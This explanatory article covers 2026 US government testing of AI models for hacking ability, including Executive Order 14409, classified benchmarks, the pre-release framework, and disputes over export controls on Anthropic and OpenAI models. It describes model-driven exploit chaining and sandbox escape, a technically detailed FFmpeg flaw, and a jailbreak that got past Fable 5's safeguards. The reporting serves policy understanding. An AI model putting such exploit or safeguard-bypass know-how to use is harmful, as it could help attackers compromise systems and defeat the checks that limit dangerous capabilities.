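# Government cyber evaluation of AI systems: classified benchmarks, voluntary pre-release testing and coordinated vulnerability scanning

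## The June 2026 order and its three instruments

In government cyber evaluations of AI systems, public agencies measure how well AI models can break into computers, usually before the models go on sale. The models are large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and code and can write software, run it and act on the results. Skill at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so governments want early access to new models to learn how dangerous they would be in the wrong hands and to get the flaws they find repaired before attackers can exploit them. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute, a government body, does the testing. In the United States, several agencies share the work, and President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 to organise it.

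The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) created three instruments: a classified benchmark, which is a secret test of a model's hacking ability; a voluntary framework, under which developers may give the government access to a model before release; and a clearinghouse that coordinates finding and fixing software flaws. The order is public, but the benchmark, its pass mark and the framework remain unpublished, so outsiders know about them from a few official remarks and from news reports that cite mostly anonymous sources.

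### Vulnerabilities, exploits and agents

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way of using it. A vulnerability can be hard to turn into an exploit. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found a flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, after people and automated tools had missed it for 16 years. FFmpeg keeps a table recording which "slice" of a video frame each small block of the picture belongs to, and marks empty entries with the number 65,535. Real videos use a handful of slices, but if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 of them, one slice has the same number as the "empty" marker. FFmpeg then treats a block that does not exist as real, writes data outside its allotted memory and crashes. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity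 capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account of the model, thought it would be hard to build a working exploit from this flaw. For a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, however, the same model wrote an exploit that gave full control of a file server to an attacker with no account on it.

Models can be good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, found a set of vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, the newer model produced 181 working exploits. In 29 more attempts, it gained control of some of the processor's registers without completing an exploit.

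A single exploit is seldom enough for an attacker. Browsers, for instance, run web pages inside a "sandbox" that isolates them from the rest of the machine, so an attacker needs further flaws to escape. Mythos Preview chained four vulnerabilities into one browser attack that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that this ability to assemble complete attacks worried Anthropic's testers most, more than the model's ability to find bugs.

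A model on its own only returns text. It becomes an agent when a scaffold, the software around it, gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The model issues a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model chooses its next command. On a network, an agent can look for reachable machines, break into one, collect the passwords stored there and use them to enter the next. Testers measure this ability on a cyber range, a simulated network with no real victims.

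The result depends on how hard the testers try. They call this effort elicitation, and it includes using better prompts, tools and scaffolds and a larger computing budget. The result also depends on the developer's safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit users' access to a model's dangerous abilities. A test with the safeguards on shows roughly what a customer could get out of the product, while a test with them off comes closer to showing what the model can do.

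### Testing a model and scanning software

Capability tests and vulnerability scans both use a model to look for software flaws. A capability test measures how well the model does this and produces a score. The flaws may be old or planted by the testers, and nobody has to repair them. A scan examines software in real use and produces a list of flaws. For each one, somebody must check that it is real, tell the people who maintain the software, and get a fix written and installed. The usual practice, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, is to tell the maintainers privately so that a fix is ready before the flaw becomes public.

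In the scanning procedure that Carlini and colleagues describe, Anthropic's team puts the software and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asks the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to check. It then produces either a report with a demonstration or an answer that it found nothing. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, the team assigns each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model ranked as most likely to contain interesting bugs. A final copy reads each report and discards the trivial ones. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely.

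A single run can both test a model and scan for vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had come close to the top of Anthropic's existing benchmarks, and a model tested on known vulnerabilities may remember the answers from its training data. The team therefore turned to zero-days, flaws that nobody had known about. A model cannot have memorised these, and somebody can repair each one it finds. The order nevertheless puts testing under section 3 and scanning under section 2(d), with different officials in charge.

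### From the 2024 agreements to a cancelled ceremony

Pre-release testing in the United States began with memoranda of understanding that the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, announced with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute would receive major new models before and after public release and, with its British counterpart, suggest safety improvements to the companies. That November, the institute formed a taskforce to involve other parts of government. The founding members listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* include the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and defends national security systems, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA),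 which defends civilian government networks. The NSA therefore had a role in model testing before the June 2026 order, initially as one member of a group chaired by a civilian institute.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits a presidential order of 29 September 2026 that told the executive branch to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

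Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but held it back from general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and open-source developers access so that they could scan and repair important software first. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and every major browser. Banks, utilities and governments were alarmed, and by early May the White House was looking for experts to advise on a formal review process, Gold reported for CNN in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*.

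On 5 May CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently handed over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements already allowed testing in classified settings. However, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold that CAISI had far less staff and computing power than the companies whose models it was testing.

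A draft executive order was ready within weeks. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* cites a former federal official who had seen the draft and described the intended change. The official said that companies had closely guided the government through earlier evaluations, explaining what they expected their models to do, but that the government now felt able to evaluate the models itself.

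The White House planned the signing for 21 May but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already in the air, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the president's adviser on AI, had telephoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that some in the industry worried voluntary review could turn into licensing and make the country lose its lead over China. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". Twelve days later he signed a revised text without ceremony, as Fortune (2026) reported, and the White House posted that it was not conducting oversight of all new models.

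### The order, clause by clause

The order assigns its tasks by office. The Secretary of War heads the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, and the National Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity for the White House. The dates in the table follow from the order's 30-day and 60-day limits.

| Clause and task | Who acts or decides | Who must be consulted | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(d): clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury Secretary | National Cyber Director; War Secretary, through the NSA director; Homeland Security Secretary, through the CISA director | 2 July 2026 |
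| 3(a): classified benchmark and threshold | Treasury Secretary; War Secretary, through the NSA director; Homeland Security Secretary, through the CISA director | White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science and technology assistant; Commerce Secretary, through the NIST director | 1 August 2026 |
| 3(a): the determination itself | NSA director | National Cyber Director; science and technology assistant; CISA director; others from the War Department | None |
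| 3(b): voluntary framework | As for the benchmark | As for the benchmark, with AI developers helping to design it | 1 August 2026 |

Under **Section 2(d)**, the clearinghouse is to coordinate and "deconflict" scanning so that several parties do not unknowingly search the same code. It is also to find and confirm vulnerabilities, and to set priorities for repairing them and distributing the patches. Participation is voluntary for companies and operators of critical infrastructure, and the clause does not require anyone to install a patch. The government launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle. Who runs it is less clear than the table suggests, because the commas in the clause allow two readings. Frazier and Rozenshtein call it Treasury-led and wonder why the finance ministry should lead it. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, takes the same words to mean that the Treasury, the NSA and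 CISA set it up together.

The term "covered frontier model" comes from Section 3(a) and means a model above a threshold of "advanced cyber capabilities". The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would fall below it. The NSA director makes the final decision. The phrase "such a determination" follows a clause about where to set the threshold, but it is usually read, including by Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, to mean that the director also decides which models are above it.

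The order does not name CAISI, although the centre has carried out 40 evaluations. Its parent, NIST, has input through the Commerce Secretary when the agencies build the benchmark, but is not among those the NSA director must consult on the determination. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's current page about itself, gives the centre the lead in *unclassified* evaluations, including those for biological and chemical risks. That suggests a division of labour with the NSA, though no published document sets one out.

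Officials are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed the right to see how its model scored. It is also unclear who runs the test. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet that accompanied the order, describes a process that industry may use to assess its own models, but the order mentions only a process for assessing them.

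Section 3(b) lists three things that developers "would be able to" do under the framework. They can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. They can give the government access to a covered model, on terms that protect the model's confidentiality and the developer's intellectual property. They can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners who will receive the model early, mainly to defend critical infrastructure. The developer initiates each step, and the order sets no penalty for not participating.

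The government's access lasts for up to 30 days and ends when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Much of the press, including O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, mistakenly has it ending at public release. The public receives the model after the partners do, and the order puts no limit on how long the partners' period may last. A developer could use the full 30 days, then give hospitals and banks six weeks to patch their systems, and still comply with the order when it released the model publicly about ten weeks after handing it to the government. The word "other" also implies that the drafters counted the government as a trusted partner.

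The draft that Trump declined to sign in May had the same sequence with a longer window, of up to 90 days. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full, and the rest of the text matches the signed order almost word for word. Few outlets besides the Washington Times (2026) noticed that the 90 days came before release to partners, which itself precedes public release. Ninety days is a long time in this industry, where developers had recently released six models in three months, according to Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to BGR, which found only one other notable change between the draft and the signed order, which added the Commerce Secretary above the NIST director in the chain of consultation. BGR's managing director Sean Cooksey, formerly counsel to Vice President JD Vance,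 thought that Sacks had perhaps won a delay but lost the larger dispute, since Trump went on to sign practically the same document.

**Section 3(c)**, which was already in the draft, says that nothing in section 3 may be read as authorising a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. The disclaimer applies only to that section and leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact. Later in June the administration used export controls to block foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, and OpenAI, at the administration's request, limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to customers it had approved, as O'Brien reported. A closing provision says that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer whose model the government kept for 40 days could not sue under the order alone.

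### What is known of the August framework

Officials have said little on the record. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, a White House official said on Monday 3 August that the framework had been complete by the deadline and that talks with industry about next steps were under way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official did not claim that the framework was classified, but said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

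The next day White House staff went through the finished text with companies. Semafor reported that even the large developers had not seen the final details before that meeting, and that its sources expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already in progress. Three people familiar with the discussions then told Axios that the administration would not publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The order does not require publication. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act.

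Most of what outsiders know of the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Scoop*, which drew on several people briefed on the 4 August meetings. By their account, a covered frontier model must be closed-source, meaning that the developer does not release its weights (the numbers that make it work). It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. A person familiar with the briefing also told Nolan that these two conditions lack clear definitions. If the account is right, the framework's definition differs from the order's, which uses only a score on a cyber benchmark and treats open and closed models alike. The reports do not explain how the two definitions fit together. The classified threshold may supply the missing definitions, in which case a developer without access to it could not tell whether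 its model is covered.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are excluded for now, but officials at the meeting said they were considering an extension to cover them, according to sources cited in *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). Axios reported that the framework explicitly excludes any restriction on open models after their release.

During the 30 days, the same sources said, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". It is unclear whose employees this means. Nolan took the phrase to cover the developer's own staff, which would be a considerable demand because AI companies use unreleased models internally. It could equally refer to government reviewers, since the order asks for protection against insider risk. Officials from several offices would carry out the review, with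 no single agency in charge. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible rather than early versions. This is slightly at odds with section 3(b), which lets a developer ask about a model still under development.

Mitchell reported that some attendees felt they had received little guidance, while others attributed the lack of guidance to a framework that would change with the technology. The trusted partners remained unnamed, and Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify.

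On 27 August DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, described the agency as taking a key role in the testing programme; its deputy director would not say which companies were participating. Access to "all" models would go beyond section 3(b), which offers the government access to covered ones. By 10 September the framework was still unpublished, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted. Two weeks later, Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* relayed a Politico report, based on a senior administration official and one other person, that the White House had asked the two companies to keep new models from British testers until a US review. The stated aim was to secure American systems before the models went to partners. Section 3(b) sets out the same sequence, applied in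 this case to an allied government whose institute had been working with the American one since 2024.

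## The case for classified tests with willing companies

The administration presents the order as a partnership. The White House fact sheet contrasts "working hand-in-hand with American industry" with what it calls the Biden administration's top-down regulation. Supporters outside government have added their own reasons. The combined argument is that AI models became much better at hacking in 2026, and that how dangerous this is depends partly on secrets only the government holds. It adds that companies share more when officials promise confidentiality, and that a voluntary programme can start at once, while a law could take years.

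### The jump in hacking ability

The usual evidence for the jump is Mythos Preview's record with Firefox exploits. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) added that, according to Anthropic's testers, the model could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. Maintainers often disclose a flaw when they release the fix, and attackers can then use the details against anyone who has not installed it. A hospital that installs updates monthly could once hope to finish before most attackers were ready, but it cannot count on that if an exploit takes only hours to build.

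More than one company had models with this ability. In June more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good". They were objecting to the export controls on Anthropic, but their point also supports a standing test for every leading developer. Anthropic itself estimated that comparable tools could be widely available within six to 24 months, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*.

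The government had no such test ready in April. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes a hastily assembled White House task force and an impromptu meeting with the heads of the big banks. CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien collected staff views from another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Its executive director, Jenny Marron, welcomed the order for starting to build the institutions the country needs to detect and recover from AI security crises.

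### What only the government knows

A developer can test whether its model can break into a simulated company network, but it does not know how the Pentagon's secret networks are built, which flaws foreign spies already use, or how well China defends its own systems. Suppose two models get the same score on a public test, but the second is far better at attacking an old communications system that the military still uses. A software company would rank them as equally dangerous, while the NSA would worry much more about the second. Supporters add that developers cannot train a model on test questions they have never seen.

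Microsoft made a milder version of this point when it signed its testing agreement in May. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, told Gold that the company regularly tests its own models but that CAISI offers additional "technical, scientific and national security expertise".

Inside the government, the argument came up in a dispute over whether the NSA could keep using Mythos. The Pentagon had banned Anthropic's products from military use after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's own systems, according to a New York Times article republished as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). A senior official who had recently left the government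 said that giving it up would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". The agency kept the model on an "experimental" basis, using it to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

This is a strong argument for letting the NSA use the models but a weaker one for letting it evaluate them. Use does help with evaluation, since running a model against real networks reveals things about it that no simulation would show. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own interest in the flaws a model finds and may want to keep some of them secret for its own use.

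### The Mythos exercise on government systems

The most striking evidence for the arrangement is an exercise in which Mythos looked for flaws in sensitive government systems. The exercise became widely known when Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, mentioned it at a Banking Committee hearing on 11 June. Citing General Joshua Rudd, the NSA director, Warner said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

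An unnamed US official later gave a more modest account in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies on the tests through Project Glasswing, and that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

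Warner may have misunderstood Rudd. After The Economist repeated Warner's remark, its defence editor posted on X that a US official had told him the senator did. According to that account, reported in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), Mythos had been part of a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack an organisation's own networks to find weaknesses before an enemy does.

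The Associated Press version is safer to use, but it relies on one anonymous official and doesn't include the number of flaws, their severity, or a comparison with what the NSA's human testers would have found in the same time. It still supports the claim that some tests need the government, because no company could have used a model to test those networks on its own authority.

The exercise also predated the August framework, so intelligence agencies and a willing company could evidently cooperate without it. But when the export controls made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 in June, parts of the NSA lost access too. According to the editor's post, the agency's red teams could no longer use Mythos because their authority to do so came through Project Glasswing. The administration has since lifted the controls. A supporter of the order could reasonably conclude that the NSA needs its own standing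 agreement, although a voluntary agreement would not have protected the agency's access from a decision made elsewhere in the government.

### Confidentiality and speed

A thief who copied an unreleased model with its safeguards removed from a government computer would have both a trade secret and a hacking tool. IFP points out that companies already keep much of what they know about their models' abilities from competitors. The protections in section 3(b) are meant to address both risks.

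CAISI's record suggests that such promises work, since developers often gave it models with weakened safeguards, although NIST did not say how many of the evaluations used them. In a more recent case, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA said on 2 December 2026 that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). They did not name the affected systems, which keeps attackers from learning where to look but also prevents outsiders from checking the conclusion.

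None of this requires the results to stay secret as well, and keeping them secret is harder to defend than keeping the access confidential. The British institute also tests unreleased models, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents list several of the vulnerabilities it found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

The argument from speed rests partly on the limits of executive authority. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told SecureWorld (*Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, 2026) that voluntary review is "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress", because existing national security statutes offer no obvious way to compel companies to submit their models. The administration had sent Congress a framework for AI legislation in March, but it had not become law when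 Trump signed the order. Officials say they finished the voluntary framework within the order's 60-day deadline.

Agreements are also easier to change than statutes. By May, CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements to fit new instructions from the Commerce Secretary. Supporters could now also cite the administration's separate AI accord. On 3 December, officials and six companies, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, set dates for some of its commitments, including hiring an outside auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the month (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). It is not yet known whether the companies will meet those dates.

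Technology executives praised the order in public. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it "an important step", and Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said it would help keep America in the lead, according to Business Today (2026). This praise should be treated with some caution, because executives may be reluctant to criticize the administration openly. One who had attended the August briefing told the New York Times that exempting open models made no sense, since they can be just as dangerous, but refused to be named for fear of angering the administration.

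### The NSA decides, and CAISI keeps testing

Supporters of early access did not all want the NSA in charge. In May, Commerce Department officials and national security aides were fighting over who should evaluate the models, a dispute one person called a "knife fight" (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*). Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies to lack early access to models useful for hacking, but he wanted the Commerce Department to have a role too (Defense One, *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026).

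The administration has not explained its choice in detail. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government, gives the likely reasons. The NSA has one of the government's largest concentrations of cyber talent. Its director also commands US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in cyberspace, and is the "National Manager" responsible for the security of classified and military networks. The same official therefore decides whether a model is dangerous and must defend some of its most likely targets.

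In return, the NSA can also help companies protect their technology. Trump told the agency's AI Security Center to do this for willing developers in a national security memorandum issued the same month as the order. That could mean joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff, or defences against "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers.

The same memorandum required defence and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. That helps explain why the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland on 27 August, "We want access to all the models." As DiMolfetta noted, "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, installing it on government computers, or receiving it to test the security of classified networks. Only some of these uses relate to deciding whether a model is covered.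 Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased system, so his remark is better evidence of what the NSA wants than of what the framework has delivered.

CAISI kept the agreements with the companies and the experience of testing their models. It also chairs Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), an interagency taskforce formed in 2024 whose founding members included the Pentagon's AI office, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST. Members develop tests together and can join CAISI's evaluations, so an NSA specialist can examine a model that a company has supplied under a Commerce Department agreement. The taskforce also covers chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological dangers, which the order's cyber threshold leaves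 out. That breadth may matter more than one would expect from the order, because officials reportedly told companies in August that the review would also check whether new models could help make biological weapons.

Some supporters feared that the NSA's larger role would weaken CAISI. In June officials told the centre to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, responded on 26 June with a letter to two of the president's advisers (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He called the NSA's expertise "critical" but asked that CAISI continue its work alongside the agency and publish its research where possible. OpenAI went further and argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations.

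The two bodies still work together. In October, the renamed CAISSI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center (also renamed) and CISA issued joint guidance on what developers should do when an AI agent escapes its controls during training or testing, as ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### Staff and computing power

Even people who like the design doubt that the government can carry it out. CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 financial year. IFP estimated that CAISI needed at least $84 million a year to do all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan, and $26 million for a minimal version. The White House requested $27 million for 2027, but it prepared that request before Mythos appeared. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, but credits CAISI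 with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. CISA, which helps run the classified benchmark, has lost about a third of its staff in a year.

Supporters reply that the agreements partly make up for CAISI's limited resources. Developers give CAISI their models, so it does not have to build its own or guess at their abilities from outside. Jessica Ji, the Georgetown researcher who had pointed out how small CAISI was, also told Gold that the new partnerships could make testing easier by providing more resources. TRAINS lets the centre borrow specialists, and giving the determination to the NSA brings in a far larger agency.

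This reply addresses the problem of access better than the problem of labour. Besides elicitation, testers have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or the question was faulty. A company can do some of that work, but then the government is relying on the company's account of its own product.

Classified tests need secure computers, because running secret questions on a developer's ordinary servers could reveal them to the developer. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that advanced chips were especially scarce at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which had budgeted too little in past years for suitable facilities. The agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud. That month the NSA and Cyber Command set up a joint task force to work out how to run commercial models safely on their most secret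 networks, and the June memorandum ordered a plan for more computing capacity. Both steps are sensible, but new secure facilities will take much longer to build than the 60 days allowed for the benchmark.

Theo Bearman of IAPS would let qualified outside evaluators share the work, since government testers alone may not keep up with the number of new models. Rajeev Gupta, co-founder of the insurer Cowbell, suggested a body modelled on the one the American nuclear industry created after the Three Mile Island accident. AI companies would contribute money and staff, and the government would supply the authority. Bearman also warned that 30 days might be too short, because companies had already given some outside evaluators too little time to reach firm conclusions. He wanted the framework to specify what a developer must do about the government's findings before giving the model to its partners.

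## The case that voluntary review has become licensing

Within four weeks of the order's signing, the administration had banned foreigners from using one company's newest models and asked another company to hold back its own. Critics on the left and the right concluded that developers now need permission to release a powerful model. They call this de facto licensing, meaning no law requires a licence but companies behave as though one did.

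Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the argument most fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but he argues that the administration now sets the standards for new models and decides who gets them early and when the public may have them, without a statute and almost entirely in secret. He allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He mainly fears that a president with a record of punishing opponents could use this power against a company he disliked.

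The best-known version from the right is *What Should Be Done*, an essay by Dean Ball that the Foundation for American Innovation published on 26 June 2026. When Trump signed the order, Ball argued that it set up a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and he thought the events of June had proved him right. He complains that nobody knows what a company must do to get approval, including the officials who give it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, summarises the rest of the essay as saying that the security problems are real, but that officials will keep refusing by default until they have rules.

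### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, which went only to Project Glasswing partners, but had much stronger safeguards against hacking. A source close to Anthropic, cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said that the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. Another, cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, said that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

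On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called officials about a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the next day the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, even an Anthropic employee in California, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone.

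The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Officials told Fox Business that it unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. When Anthropic later repeated the work with other models, less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. These are the company's own tests, but Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

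The two sides also disagree about what happened on the telephone calls. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks wrote on X that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a senior White House official told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix anything.

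Officials may have had a second reason, separate from the problem Anthropic was being asked to fix. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that someone in China had obtained Mythos. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of use by Chinese or Russian military intelligence as its justification, which fits that report better than it fits a flaw in Fable's safeguards.

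The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let about 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. He wrote in the letter, without elaborating, that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more coding work that was harmless.

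In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised to expand the government's early access to its most advanced models, provide staff and computing power for testing them, and participate in the clearinghouse. The order had made all of this optional. Anthropic says some of these commitments continued existing work, and it had been giving the government models to test since 2024, but it made the promises on the day the government lifted the ban.

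### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners, though OpenAI never received an export control letter. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

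OpenAI agreed to the limited preview reluctantly, because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others who need them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the preview on X as "bad news". But the company's post can also support the other side of the argument, since it gives a safety reason too. OpenAI said it was using a phased release partly because benchmarks cannot capture every way such a capable model might be used.

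Over the next two weeks CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Mitchell that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official objected to the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release were up to the company.

GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July. That day Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He did not say what the changes were. He thought government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next one to go more smoothly.

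### How pressure works without a mandate

The most direct form of pressure is the letter that Anthropic received. Export lawyers call it an "is-informed" letter, because the Commerce Department privately informs one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often used such letters to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters take effect at once, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that they do not need the sign-off from other departments that a licence application normally gets.

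Kessler also connected this power to the order. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stray from the order's pathway, according to S&P Global (2026). The condition about straying from the pathway is the reporter's paraphrase. If the paraphrase is accurate, this is the critics' best evidence, because a named official with the power to carry out the threat made it in public.

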